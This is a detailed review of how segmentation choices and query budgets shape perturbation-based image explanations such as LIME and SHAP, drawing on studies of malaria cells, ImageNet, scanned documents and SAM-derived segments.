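Each masked input requires one run of the model and yields one number. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) use communication theory to study how much can be learned from a limited number of these outputs. They treat the scores as a message and each output as a noisy signal that carries some information about it. In their main formulation, the output for a mask is the sum of the visible units' scores plus random noise. The noise represents both real randomness and everything about the model that a linear surrogate can't express.

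Suppose an image has d units, only k of them have a nonzero score, and the aim is just to find out which ones. If every selection of k units is equally likely, identifying the right one requires

H = log₂ C(d, k)

bits of information, where C(d, k) again counts the possible selections. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Karakaya and Ercetin call H the entropy of the support, the support being the set of units with nonzero scores.

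With k = 5, an image of 50 units has about 2.1 million possible supports (sets of five units), so specifying one takes about 21 bits. An image of 200 units has about 2.5 billion, so specifying one takes about 31 bits. Quadrupling the number of units therefore increases the information needed by only about half.

The query budget T has to be large enough to supply this information. When d is much larger than k, H is roughly k log₂(d/k), and a necessary condition for reliably finding the support is

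T > (k/C) · log₂(d/k).

C without brackets is an upper limit on how many bits one query can provide about the scores. With Gaussian noise, a query provides ½ · log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits, where V is the output variance that comes from not knowing the scores and σ² is the noise variance. If V is three times σ², this is one bit. With the exact entropy, 50 units would then need at least 21 queries and 200 units at least 31.

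If the message contains more information per query than each query can provide, and this shortfall stays constant, the theorem behind this condition implies that the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. Choosing better masks or improving how the surrogate is fitted cannot prevent this.

Estimating all the scores is much more expensive than finding a few important units. Suppose every unit may matter, the scores lie between −B and B, and the aim is to know each one to a resolution of δ. Karakaya and Ercetin's condition for this dense case is approximately

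T > (d/C) · log₂(B/δ).

The required budget now grows in proportion to d. If B is 16 times δ and each query again provides at most one bit, the minimum is 200 queries for 50 units and 800 queries for 200 units. A budget of 300 queries would exceed the minimum for 50 units but fall short of it for 200.

The sparse case is less reassuring than it looks, because it keeps k fixed as d grows. That makes sense when the extra units are irrelevant background. But cutting the same photograph more finely also divides the important object into more units. A face that covers 5 of 50 segments will cover about 20 of 200, and identifying 20 units out of 200 takes about 90 bits, compared with 31 for identifying 5 out of 200. The requirement then grows roughly in proportion to d, even though most of the picture is still irrelevant.

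Each query may also provide less information. Suppose the face contributes 1 to the output, split equally among its segments, and a coin toss decides whether each segment is visible. With 5 segments the variance of the output is 0.05, but with 20 it is 0.0125, because almost every mask now hides close to half of the face. In this example, the information from a fixed number of queries would fall as the segments get smaller, whereas Karakaya and Ercetin assume it stays roughly constant, and their simulation is consistent with this assumption.

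### The astronaut experiment

Karakaya and Ercetin also tested the idea on a widely used test photograph of an astronaut. Instead of a trained classifier, they used an artificial scoring function that sums the pixel intensities inside a rectangle around the face and adds noise, so the true scores are known in advance. They divided the photograph into d superpixels with SLIC, ran the function on 300 random masks, fitted a linear surrogate and measured the correlation between the surrogate's scores and the true ones.

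With few superpixels, the map showed the face clearly. With a budget of around 300 queries, the correlation stayed high while the number of superpixels was well below half the budget. It began to fall quickly near 150 superpixels and headed towards zero at around 300. In a separate illustration with 800 queries, a map with about 60 superpixels located the face, but one that scored some 10,000 pixels separately did not.

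This demonstrates how a fixed budget can ruin a fine-grained explanation, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. The experiment measures correlation, whereas the theorem concerns exact recovery, under which an explanation that finds only four of the five important units is a failure. A fall near d = T also has a simpler explanation. A linear fit has as many unknowns as equations there, so small errors in the outputs can cause large errors in the scores. How strongly this applies depends on the type of fit, which the paper reports inconsistently. The text describes ridge regression, which shrinks all the scores, while the caption names Lasso, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

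The scoring function is also far simpler than a real image classifier. It only adds up intensities, so it has no redundancy or interactions between parts of the face. The thresholds of T/2 and T therefore aren't general rules for how many superpixels to use.

Two of Karakaya and Ercetin's other simulations suggest that real explanations need more queries than the minimum. In one, two of twelve units mattered. Checking every pair succeeded with about the number of queries the theory predicts, but Lasso needed more and ordinary least squares needed the most. In the other, they added interactions between pairs of units and used fewer queries than units. Once the interactions were about as strong as the individual effects, both types of linear fit kept making errors even without random noise. Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that a similar limit applies when a text has too many tokens, but they ran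 no experiment on text.

*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) provides some evidence for real classifiers. It introduces EAGLE, a method that tracks how uncertain each score is and picks the masks that should reduce the uncertainty most. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the masks, a number of queries proportional to d is enough for a given accuracy. In the experiment, the budget stayed at 500 while the number of SLIC segments rose from 10 to 45.

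The reduction in uncertainty shrank as the number of segments grew, for both ImageNet photographs and MNIST handwritten digits. The consistency of explanations across repeated runs levelled off above 20 segments for the photographs but got worse above 20 for the digits. Even at 45 segments there were 11 queries per unit, so a shortage of queries is unlikely to be the whole reason for the decline. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, or about 17 for each of 45 segments, and the paper attributes the decline to the lack of structure in such small images. Weak removal may also have contributed.

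Choosing masks well can reduce the number of queries needed. On ImageNet, EAGLE needed 200 queries to match the consistency that BayesLIME, an earlier method of the same family, reached with 500. According to Lindl and colleagues, LIME typically uses 1,000 masked images per explanation. With 50 to 100 superpixels, that gives 10 to 20 queries per superpixel, which would be ample by the standard of the astronaut experiment. An ordinary input image has 50,176 pixels, so scoring each pixel separately would leave about one query for every 50 pixels.

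### What a large unit can conceal

Large units need fewer queries and are easier to hide, but they can merge opposing effects. Suppose one segment of a photograph contains a dog's muzzle, which raises the probability of "Eskimo dog" by 0.5, and a pet collar, which lowers it by 0.4. If the two don't interact, the segment scores +0.1. A patch of snow that scores +0.2 would rank above it, although the muzzle and the collar each matter more.

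More queries wouldn't help, because +0.1 is the correct score for that segment. Showing the positive and negative totals separately can avoid the cancellation, but this requires separate scores for the muzzle and the collar.

Large units also obscure the location of the evidence. Dividing an image of 224 by 224 pixels into five equal segments leaves about 10,000 pixels in each. If a classifier relies on a logo of 20 by 20 pixels, the map colours the whole segment containing it, an area about 25 times as large as the logo. If the same segment also contains a horse, a reader can't tell from the map whether the model uses the logo or the horse.

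*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) breaks the model's output into effects of single pixels and effects of pixels in combination. In this framework, hiding a patch and reading the result as a pixel map assigns each of its pixels the sum of all the effects within the patch. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) criticises this because a pixel can receive credit for an interaction that doesn't involve it, so the sum is a valid score only for the patch as a whole.

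Sliding a large patch across the image in small steps produces a finer-looking map, but only a limited gain in spatial precision. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), Agarwal and Nguyen moved a patch of 29 by 29 pixels in steps of 3 pixels, which gave a map of 66 by 66 scores. Two neighbouring patches share about 90% of their pixels, so their scores mostly reflect the same evidence. Agarwal and Nguyen note that researchers often choose the patch's size, step and colour by rule of thumb, and that changing them can alter the map radically.

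Hiding a large area can also produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. With five equal segments, hiding one removes a fifth of the picture, so LIME has no lightly masked images to weight more heavily. If a black block covers most of a dog, the output may fall because the dog is hidden or because the model has never seen a picture with such a block. For scanned documents, where layout and white space carry meaning, Telnoff and colleagues warn that segments that ignore this structure can produce implausible masked pages.

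Small segments can still produce unnatural images when a method hides many of them at once. If the method hides each segment with a 50% chance, half of the picture is missing on average, whatever the segment size. Large segments leave a few big gaps and small ones leave many little gaps, and both are uncommon in ordinary photographs.

How unnatural the result is also depends on the fill. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 real photographs with five masked versions of each, using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features an image classifier computes from them. A lower score means the sets are more alike. LIME's average colours scored 30.5 and LaMa's inpainting 6.7. DeepFill, an older inpainting network, scored 56.5, so generated content was not always closer to real photographs than plain colour. The comparison did not vary the size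 of the segments. It also measured realism, not whether the fill removed what was there, so the photograph with the repainted rose hips would do well although nothing had disappeared from it.

Very coarse units make sampling unnecessary. Five segments have only 32 possible masks, so one can run the model on all of them and compute exact Shapley values for the chosen fill.

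## How much does an image explanation change when the superpixels are drawn differently?

Researchers have rarely measured the effect of a segmentation directly, by redrawing the segments while keeping the image, classifier and explanation method fixed, and comparing the two maps. They usually score each explanation separately, by its overlap with a region that people marked or by a deletion or insertion test, and compare the scores. Two maps can get the same score while highlighting different parts of the image, so a difference in scores is only an indirect sign of how much the explanation changed. The number and shape of the segments also tend to change together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

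### Parasites in blood cells

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues made an early comparison in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to recognise malaria in microscope images of blood cells, and it classified 96% of the test images correctly. They chose 100 images of infected cells with a single visible sign of the parasite and marked the relevant area by hand. The network recognised 85 of these cells as infected. For those 85, they compared the marked area with LIME's highest-scoring superpixel using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap.

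They tried four segmentation algorithms: Quickshift, SLIC, Felzenszwalb's algorithm and Compact-Watershed. Felzenszwalb's algorithm joins neighbouring pixels unless there is a strong edge between them. Compact-Watershed treats the edges in an image as ridges in a landscape, floods the landscape from a set of starting points and draws a border wherever two floods meet. It also includes a term that keeps the segments compact.

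LIME's default Quickshift agreed least with the marked areas, with an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.52. Felzenszwalb's algorithm reached 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and Compact-Watershed 0.98. Schallner and colleagues had tuned those three to maximise this average but had left Quickshift at its defaults, so the comparison isn't fair. When they tuned Quickshift as well, it rose to 0.89. Tuning therefore raised its score by 0.37, about four times the remaining gap between it and Compact-Watershed.

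The highest scores are also suspicious. Compact-Watershed's results had a standard deviation of only 0.006 over the 85 images, and a single complete miss would have raised that to about 0.1. For these scores to be right, LIME's best superpixel must have matched the hand-marked area almost pixel for pixel every time, which is hard to believe. The calculation may also have counted background pixels outside both the superpixel and the marked area as agreement. If a parasite covers 2% of an image, a superpixel of the same size in entirely the wrong place still agrees with the marking on 96% of the pixels. Compact-Watershed's small superpixels would then score well almost regardless of their position.

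Even a correct overlap score would measure how well an explanation agrees with people, not how faithful it is to the network. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the cell, an explanation that correctly highlighted the stain would have scored 0. Schallner and colleagues planned a second test on stressed tobacco plants but dropped it because the classifier got only half of the test images right. They warn that their ranking isn't universal, and expect Compact-Watershed to do worse where the evidence is large and uneven.

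### Squares against superpixels

Pihlgren and Främling made a much larger comparison. They took one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and explained the top predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They divided each image either into a seven-by-seven grid or with SLIC started from 49 centres, so both methods gave nearly the same number of segments. They combined these segmentations with several ways of drawing masks, several query budgets and five ways of turning the outputs into scores. This gave more than 300 combinations and took close to a billion runs of the networks.

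They judged every combination by SRG, measured in percentage points of the predicted class's probability.

The masks had soft edges, like those of RISE, and faded the hidden segments into the average colour of ImageNet. The same masked images can give one score per segment or one per pixel. A pixel's score blends the scores of nearby segments, weighted by how strongly each segment's mask covers that pixel.

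| Segments | Scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid | per segment | 14.9% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| 7×7 grid | per pixel | 16.5% | 16.8% | 16.7% | 17.8% |
| SLIC | per segment | 17.1% | 17.4% | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| SLIC | per pixel | 17.6% | 18.2% | 18.3% | 18.8% |

The column names refer only to the final calculation. PDA (prediction difference analysis) takes the original output and subtracts the average output when a segment is hidden. The table leaves out the fifth calculation, CIU, because Pihlgren and Främling ran it with fewer kinds of mask. All figures are averages over the networks, mask designs and budgets, and the rows all use the same smoothing.

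Replacing the grid with SLIC raised the per-segment scores by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the best and worst calculations within any one row differ by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that segmentation matters more than the calculation, although papers usually present the calculation as their main contribution and rarely examine segmentation. That conclusion depends on SRG treating grids and superpixels alike, which isn't certain.

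Per-pixel scores raised the grid's results by another 1.6 to 2.1 points without any new runs of the network, but raised SLIC's by at most 0.8. For LIME, SLIC's advantage over the grid therefore shrank from 2.4 to 1.4 points when both used per-pixel scores. The blending may correct some of the error that arises because the edges of objects rarely line up with the grid.

### Fifty masks for 49 segments

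The averages in the table mix small and large query budgets, and the budget mattered far more than the segmentation. With random masks, LIME's average SRG was 6.8% at 50 masks and 24.1% at 400. Raising the budget to 4,000 masks, or 8,000 for ResNet-50, added only another 1.7 points.

The poor result at 50 masks probably comes mainly from having only as many masks as unknowns, rather than from the photographs. A linear surrogate for 49 segments has 50 unknowns, counting the constant. Karakaya and Ercetin's astronaut experiment also broke down when the two numbers were equal. In that case, small errors in the outputs can cause large errors in the scores. Here the output errors include any interactions between segments that a linear model can't express.

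Two other results support this explanation. PDA and RISE, which take averages instead of solving equations, reached 16.0% with the same number of random masks. LIME reached 13.3% when the masks hid one segment at a time. That design also needs about 50 masks, but each coefficient is the difference between two outputs. So 50 queries provided enough information for a mediocre explanation, but fitting a linear model to random masks wasted much of it.

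The calculations are almost interchangeable only when there are many more masks than segments. At 50 random masks, choosing RISE over LIME made a difference of 9.2 points, several times the effect of switching from the grid to SLIC. Using finer segments without adding masks therefore makes the choice of calculation matter more.

### Does the best segmentation depend on the number of segments?

Pihlgren and Främling tested only one level of granularity. In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) varied the size of SLIC superpixels to find good settings for LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (which hides one superpixel at a time), so that they could compare these methods with their own. On images from both ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the area under the curve depended on superpixel size, and neither the smallest nor the largest size was best. They recommend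 values between 40 and 80, and used 75 for ImageNet and 58 for COCO.

These values are hard to apply elsewhere because the supplement reports them as "superpixel size" without a unit. SLIC takes the desired number of segments as a setting, so 75 may mean 75 segments, and a higher value would then mean finer segments. If it meant 75 pixels on a side, a higher value would mean coarser segments, and a photograph 224 pixels wide would have only about nine. Under either reading, the sweep shows that a middle setting worked best and that the three methods are sensitive to it.

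With the chosen settings, the methods still scored differently on the same superpixels. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the insertion score was 76.6% for LIME, 70.2% for feature ablation and 64.5% for KernelSHAP. This seems to contradict the finding that the calculation matters little, but when Sun and colleagues tested three other networks on ImageNet, LIME and KernelSHAP were never more than about one point apart. Such an inconsistent difference may reflect the masks or other settings that came with each method, which is why Pihlgren and Främling object to comparing complete methods.

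The number of segments can also change which segmentation algorithm ranks highest. Walther, Giraud and Clément (2026), in *SUPERVISE*, compared 31 superpixel algorithms on seven image collections, using 20 measures of the segments themselves and no classifier or explanation. For 200 outdoor photographs with outlines drawn by several people, they ranked the algorithms separately over four ranges of segment count, from 50–500 to 400–1,200.

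Rankings by segmentation accuracy (how well segments stay inside the marked objects) and by regularity of shape were fairly stable. Rankings by how well the borders follow the drawn outlines changed much more. One algorithm, NNSC, came 8th in its best range and 27th in its worst, so a researcher who tested it at a single level could have judged it to be among the best or the worst.

SLIC's rank was steadier, staying between 14th and 16th for outlines, while a plain grid came 30th in every range. SLIC was also more accurate than the grid in every range. The advantage that Pihlgren and Främling measured is therefore probably not specific to 49 segments, at least if it came from following objects. The comparison offers no similar support for the malaria ranking, because its 31 methods don't include Quickshift, Felzenszwalb's algorithm or Compact-Watershed.

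Walther and colleagues also show that superpixel algorithms don't always produce the number of segments requested. One request for 350 produced 356 with one algorithm and 427 with another. Since many measures improve as segments get smaller, the second algorithm would gain an advantage just by making more of them. Walther and colleagues correct for this by comparing algorithms at the number of segments actually produced, and estimate that only 40% of the literature does the same. In an explanation, the extra segments would also use more of the query budget.

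They leave open whether any of these measures predicts performance in later tasks. For explanations, a border that follows an object closely could even be a disadvantage, because a segment hidden with a flat colour still shows the object's outline, as happened with the band-aid.

### Scanned documents

Algorithms that group pixels by colour and position have little information to use in scanned documents, which are mostly blank paper with thin black marks and lack the visible object edges found in photographs. Telnoff and colleagues therefore compared superpixels with segments that follow the text on the page.

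The study trained ResNet-50 on 320,000 images from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. It used LIME to explain predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. In every case, LIME blacked out each segment with probability one half in each mask and fitted an unrestricted linear surrogate. Only the segmentation and the number of masks changed, with the number ranging from 100 to 8,000 per explanation.

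Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tested text boxes, the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. They also tested a four-by-four grid that ignores the text. The remaining versions kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with a grid. With a one-by-one grid, everything outside the boxes became a single segment.

They evaluated the explanations with four measures. Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page with different random masks. R² is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The other two are the insertion and deletion scores, and the difference between them works like SRG.

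| Segments | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Boxes and 1×1 grid | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
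| Boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

The first four columns of numbers come from the paper's results table. The paper's discussion gives the grid's deletion score as 0.389 instead of the table's 0.126, and it swaps the deletion scores of SLIC and Quickshift.

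The range is far wider than for photographs: with the same network and method, insertion minus deletion goes from about zero with Quickshift to 0.733 with text boxes. Quickshift's insertion score is as low as its deletion score, so the network's confidence was low whichever segments were visible. The network apparently stopped recognising the page once black fragments covered part of it, and their order made almost no difference. Telnoff and colleagues instead take the low deletion score as a sign that confidence drops when the top segments disappear.

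The number of segments explains the differences in consistency better than how closely the segments match the document's structure. The four-by-four grid cuts through words and tables, yet it was the most consistent segmentation. In the versions that combine text boxes with a grid, the boxes stay the same while the rest of the page is divided more finely, and consistency falls at every step, from 0.875 to 0.615. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better consistency of their segmentations to a closer match with document structure, but they also acknowledge the effect of segment count. They found that pages with more segments needed more masks before their rankings settled.

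Part of the fall in consistency may come from the measure, because dividing regions that have no effect into more segments lowers the rank correlation even if the important segments keep their ranks. Suppose five segments matter and every run ranks them first, in the same order, while the rest have no effect and land in random order. With ten segments, the expected rank correlation between two runs is 0.88. With 100 segments it is 0.14, although a reader who looks only at the top five would see identical explanations.

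Coarse segments can also make an explanation look reliable. In an example from *Beyond Pixels* (2024), LIME explained a photograph of a gorilla eight times with each of several segmentations, using the same number of masks each time. The coefficients for Watershed, an older relative of Compact-Watershed, varied less between runs than those for other conventional algorithms. The paper puts this down to Watershed's overly broad segments.

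R² has a similar problem. Four of Telnoff and colleagues' seven segmentations have a lower R² than Quickshift, although they write that their segmentations fit substantially better than superpixels. With the boxes in place, R² falls as the grid gets finer and then rises again, from 0.244 with a ten-by-ten grid to 0.285 with a thirty-by-ten grid. Overfitting could produce this rise, because a surrogate with 300 coefficients fitted to 1,000 masks will reproduce about 30% of the variation in purely random outputs if it is tested on the same masks. The paper's definition of R² doesn't mention separate test masks, so Quickshift's 0.389 may be partly an artefact of its many segments.

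The version with a one-by-one grid gives the strangest result. It adds only one segment to the text boxes, yet insertion drops from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rises from 0.031 to 0.359. Insertion minus deletion is now negative, so showing the segments ranked most important first worked worse than showing them last. Yet this version has the highest R² in the table and good consistency. A single background segment that strongly affects the output could explain the high R², since the surrogate can predict much of the variation from that segment alone while getting the text boxes wrong.

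The two versions also seem to differ in what remains when every segment is hidden. With text boxes only, the background does not appear to belong to any segment, so hiding them all would leave a white page with black rectangles, while in the other version it leaves a completely black page. If so, text boxes succeed partly because this version never hides the blank paper, the ruled lines and the margins. This kind of explanation can't show whether the network relies on them.

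### The hidden identification code

Telnoff and colleagues also looked for a known shortcut in RVL-CDIP. Many of the scans carry an identification code, and the codes differ systematically between categories, so a network can learn to classify scans by their codes instead of the rest of the document. According to earlier work they cite, this affects 25% to 50% of predictions, and covering the codes lowers accuracy considerably.

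In 15 of 60 documents examined by hand, LIME with text boxes gave the code the highest score. LIME with SLIC put the code among the top five segments in only five of those 15. In the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and its worst was 71. An engineer using text boxes would have discovered the shortcut at once, while one using SLIC would probably have missed it in those ten documents. This is the clearest result showing that the choice of segments can change what a reader would conclude about the model.

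However, the count is biased toward text boxes because it includes only the 15 documents where they ranked the code first. Telnoff and colleagues do not report whether SLIC ranked the code first in any of the other 45. The figures therefore show that the two segmentations often disagree, but they don't give a detection rate for either.

Telnoff and colleagues offer dilution as the explanation. The code is small and SLIC's segments are coarse, so the code shares a segment with the surrounding background, which weakens its contribution. This is plausible for a method that averages scores over pixels, but in LIME, hiding a segment that contains the code also hides the code.

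Suppose that covering the code lowers the probability of "invoice" by 0.6 and that covering blank paper has no effect. A text box around the code then scores 0.6, and so does a segment ten times as large that contains the code and blank paper. The larger segment would locate the evidence less precisely, as with the logo and the horse, but it should still rank first. Merging regions lowers the score only if the merged segment also contains evidence against the class, as in the segment with the dog's muzzle and the collar.

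The ranks also fit badly with the idea that the segments were too coarse. A rank of 71 requires at least 71 segments on that page, so the average segment covered less than 1.5% of it, while each cell of the four-by-four grid covers 6.25%. If coarseness obscured the code, the grid should have obscured it more, but Telnoff and colleagues did not report where the grid ranked it.

Splitting, the opposite problem, is at least as likely. Telnoff and colleagues note that SLIC spread the code over several segments in one of their illustrated examples. If the network needs the whole code and three segments each contain a part, an equal-weight surrogate gives each segment a quarter of the effect, as with the three parts of the bicycle, or 0.15 instead of 0.6. Text boxes avoid this because the recognition software usually keeps a code together.

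Splitting can move the code out of first place, but it can't easily push it down to 39th. If 38 other segments had true scores above 0.15, those scores would add up to more than 5.7, while a probability can rise by at most 1. Strong negative scores elsewhere could offset the excess, but the parts of the code more likely scored close to zero, where dozens of segments have similar scores and small errors change their order.

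Random error could explain some of this. The surrogate has more coefficients to estimate with SLIC than with a handful of text boxes, and Telnoff and colleagues do not say how many masks they used for these rankings. But repeated runs with SLIC mostly agreed (average consistency 0.792), so noise alone is a weak explanation unless these ten documents were much less stable than the rest.

A third possibility is that the code had little effect on the masked pages from which the surrogate learned. Each segment has an even chance of being hidden, so about half of them are black on a typical masked page. Weighting the masks by closeness to the original hardly changes this. With 100 segments, a mask that hides 45 counts only about 1.4 times as much as one that hides 50. Under SLIC, irregular black patches cover half of the page, and the network may give "invoice" a low probability whether or not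 the code is visible. The surrogate would then correctly estimate that the code has a small average effect on half-black pages, although it has a large effect on the real one. With text boxes, the page still looks like a document if the background stays visible, and the code can make a difference.

These explanations predict different results, so simple experiments could separate them. Someone could enlarge the text box around a code with blank paper until it is as big as a SLIC segment. If the code's score drops, dilution is at work after all. Merging only the SLIC segments that touch the code would show the effect of splitting it. If the code's rank rises as the number of masks grows, its low rank was partly due to noise. To test the influence of the masked pages, one could keep SLIC's segments but hide only a few at a time.

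An even simpler check is to cover only the code in each of the 15 documents and record how far the probability falls. Telnoff and colleagues don't report this for those documents. It would confirm that the network relied on the code in those cases. So far, the evidence for that is the text-box explanations themselves and what earlier studies found for the dataset as a whole.

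## Do regions that follow objects or the model's own features explain images better?

Superpixels drawn by colour and position can join a dog's leg to the carpet or split one identification code into several pieces. Researchers have tried replacing them with regions that a segmentation network recognises as objects, regions drawn by people, regions derived from the explained network itself, and trees of nested regions. The resulting maps are usually easier to read, but it is less clear that they are more faithful, because a classifier may rely on a texture, a background or a small part of an object, and a unit that covers the whole object can't show this.

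*Beyond Pixels* gives the example of a photograph of a cross between a horse and a zebra. The classifier, EfficientNetB4, had no class for the hybrid and gave "zebra" the highest probability, 0.17. LIME highlighted the whole animal when the animal was a single segment, and areas with zebra-like markings when the animal was divided into parts. Both explanations may be correct for their units, but only the second suggests why the network gave "zebra" a higher probability than "horse".

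### Segments from a foundation model

That example uses DSEG-LIME, which takes its segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects of any kind.

1. Prompt SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points. SAM returns overlapping segments, such as a car, its door and its windshield.
2. Discard segments smaller than 500 pixels.
3. Arrange the rest in a tree. If a large enough share of one segment lies inside another, it becomes that segment's child.
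4. Take the segments at the top of the tree and assign any leftover pixels to the nearest one, so that the units cover the image without overlapping.
5. Run LIME on these units.
6. If the user has set a depth of two, add the children of the k highest-scoring units and run LIME again.

The user can choose the depth, but SAM determines which parts are available. It found no parts in a banana, so the explanation was the same at both depths. For a hermit crab that barely stood out from the sand, SAM returned the whole image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare, while SLIC at least produced several segments.

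The main experiment used 100 hand-picked images, three of them computer-generated. It compared SAM, which DSEG-LIME uses, with SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb's algorithm and Watershed, all tuned to produce about 21 segments per image. An explanation consisted of up to three high-scoring segments. One test hid those segments and counted the images whose predicted class changed. For EfficientNetB4, the count was 72 with DSEG-LIME and 33 to 44 with the other segmentations.

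The table compares DSEG-LIME with SLIC on this test for four networks. "Area" is the paper's measure of compactness, apparently the share of the image that the explanation covers.

| Network | Class changed, DSEG-LIME | Class changed, SLIC | Area, DSEG-LIME | Area, SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Vision transformer | 82 | 74 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
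| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| EfficientNetB4, depth two | 45 | 39 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

At depth one, DSEG-LIME's lead ranges from 3 images to 33. The test seems to favour units that contain a complete object. Hiding three segments removes a dog if the dog is one segment, but may leave half of it visible if SLIC has cut it into six. In the last row, the depth-two explanation covers almost the same area as the depth-one explanation, yet the class changes for 27 fewer images, which supports this reading. A companion test shows only the explanation and checks whether the class stays the same. It does for 77 images with DSEG-LIME at depth one, 63 at depth two, and 74 with SLIC. Depth two, which exposed the zebra markings that depth one concealed, therefore does worse than depth one on both tests.

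Covering more of the image may also help. In a smaller experiment with 50 images, DETR, another segmentation network, replaced SAM. Hiding the explanation changed the predicted class for 34 images, compared with 21 for SLIC. According to *Beyond Pixels*, DETR's segments often don't match anything a person would recognise, but its explanations covered 34% of the image, compared with 15% for SLIC.

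DSEG-LIME's advantage in readability is much clearer. In a study with 87 crowdworkers and 20 images, its explanations averaged 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Felzenszwalb's algorithm came next with 3.25, and Quickshift came last with 1.99. DSEG-LIME also received 60% of the top ratings. But the crowdworkers judged each explanation by their own intuition and the predicted class, so they could not know what the network had used. *Beyond Pixels* acknowledges that an intuitive explanation may not match the model's logic and offers the numerical tests as a safeguard. But those tests also favor complete objects, so they are a weak safeguard against this mismatch.

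Explain Any Concept (EAC), the method of Sun and colleagues, also uses SAM's segments but scores them with Shapley values. To reduce computation, it calculates these values from a small surrogate of the network, called a per-input equivalent, which it builds for each image. On ImageNet, its insertion scores for three networks were 13 to 23 points better than LIME's, while its deletion scores were at most 2 points better. Using whole objects as units could explain the larger gain in insertion, since restoring a complete dog makes it recognisable at once, while superpixels restore it piece by piece. But EAC differs from LIME in both its units and its calculation, so the comparison can't show how much the units contributed.

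The calculation clearly matters. *Beyond Pixels* compared EAC with DSEG-LIME, which also gets its segments from SAM, on 50 images and a ResNet. Hiding EAC's explanation changed the predicted class for 38 images, compared with 27 for DSEG-LIME, although EAC's explanations covered less than half as much of the image. EAC took about 40 times as long, and it can't explain every type of model because it relies on the network's internal representations.

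The objects SAM segments may also be wrong for the field. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) notes that someone could misapply EAC to medical images and explain a diagnosis with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

### Segments drawn by people

A specialist can supply regions that an automatic method would miss. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user draw an outline or upload a mask, such as a doctor's marking of a lesion. K-means clustering, which groups similar pixels around a chosen number of centres, then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no segment crosses it. The user can divide the lesion finely and the healthy skin coarsely.

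To test LIMEcraft's stability, Hryniewska and colleagues added noise to ten images of handwritten digits and measured how much the explanations changed. Under strong noise, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's, while under little or no noise the two gave similar results. The test favours LIMEcraft because the hand-drawn outline of the digit stayed the same while LIME recomputed all its segments from the noisy pixels. It also doesn't measure faithfulness, since a stable explanation can still be wrong.

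Twenty people then tried both tools on five photographs. They rated LIMEcraft higher on every question and particularly liked choosing their own segments, but they disagreed about whether they would use it in future.

The main weakness, as Hryniewska and colleagues also point out, is that people won't outline something they don't notice or don't expect to matter. LIMEcraft still scores everything outside the outline, so an overlooked cue doesn't disappear from the explanation, but it divides that area automatically with k-means. An engineer who didn't know about the identification codes on scanned documents would get automatic segments where a hand-drawn one would have helped.

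### Segments from the network's own activations

*Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) groups pixels by how the explained network responds to them. Each layer of an image network produces a grid of numbers called activations. The paper's method, Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS), enlarges the grids from several layers to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a list of numbers from each layer. It rescales these lists to keep the larger layers from dominating, joins them and uses k-means to sort the pixels into K groups. Each connected area of one group becomes a superpixel. NAS then averages the pixel scores from an existing method over each superpixel.

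One of their examples is a photograph of a person with a car, classified by networks trained on STL-10, which has ten classes and none for people. SLIC and Felzenszwalb's algorithm outlined parts of the person. NAS, using five groups and the three deepest of the five extracted layers, gave the person no separate segment, and the segments that covered the person also contained the car's wheels. Boubekki and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that the network doesn't treat the person as relevant to recognising a car.

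That conclusion depends on the settings. The person got her own segment with ten groups instead of five, and also with five groups when the clustering included shallower layers. K-means starts from random centres, so two runs with the same settings can differ, as two of the paper's figures do.

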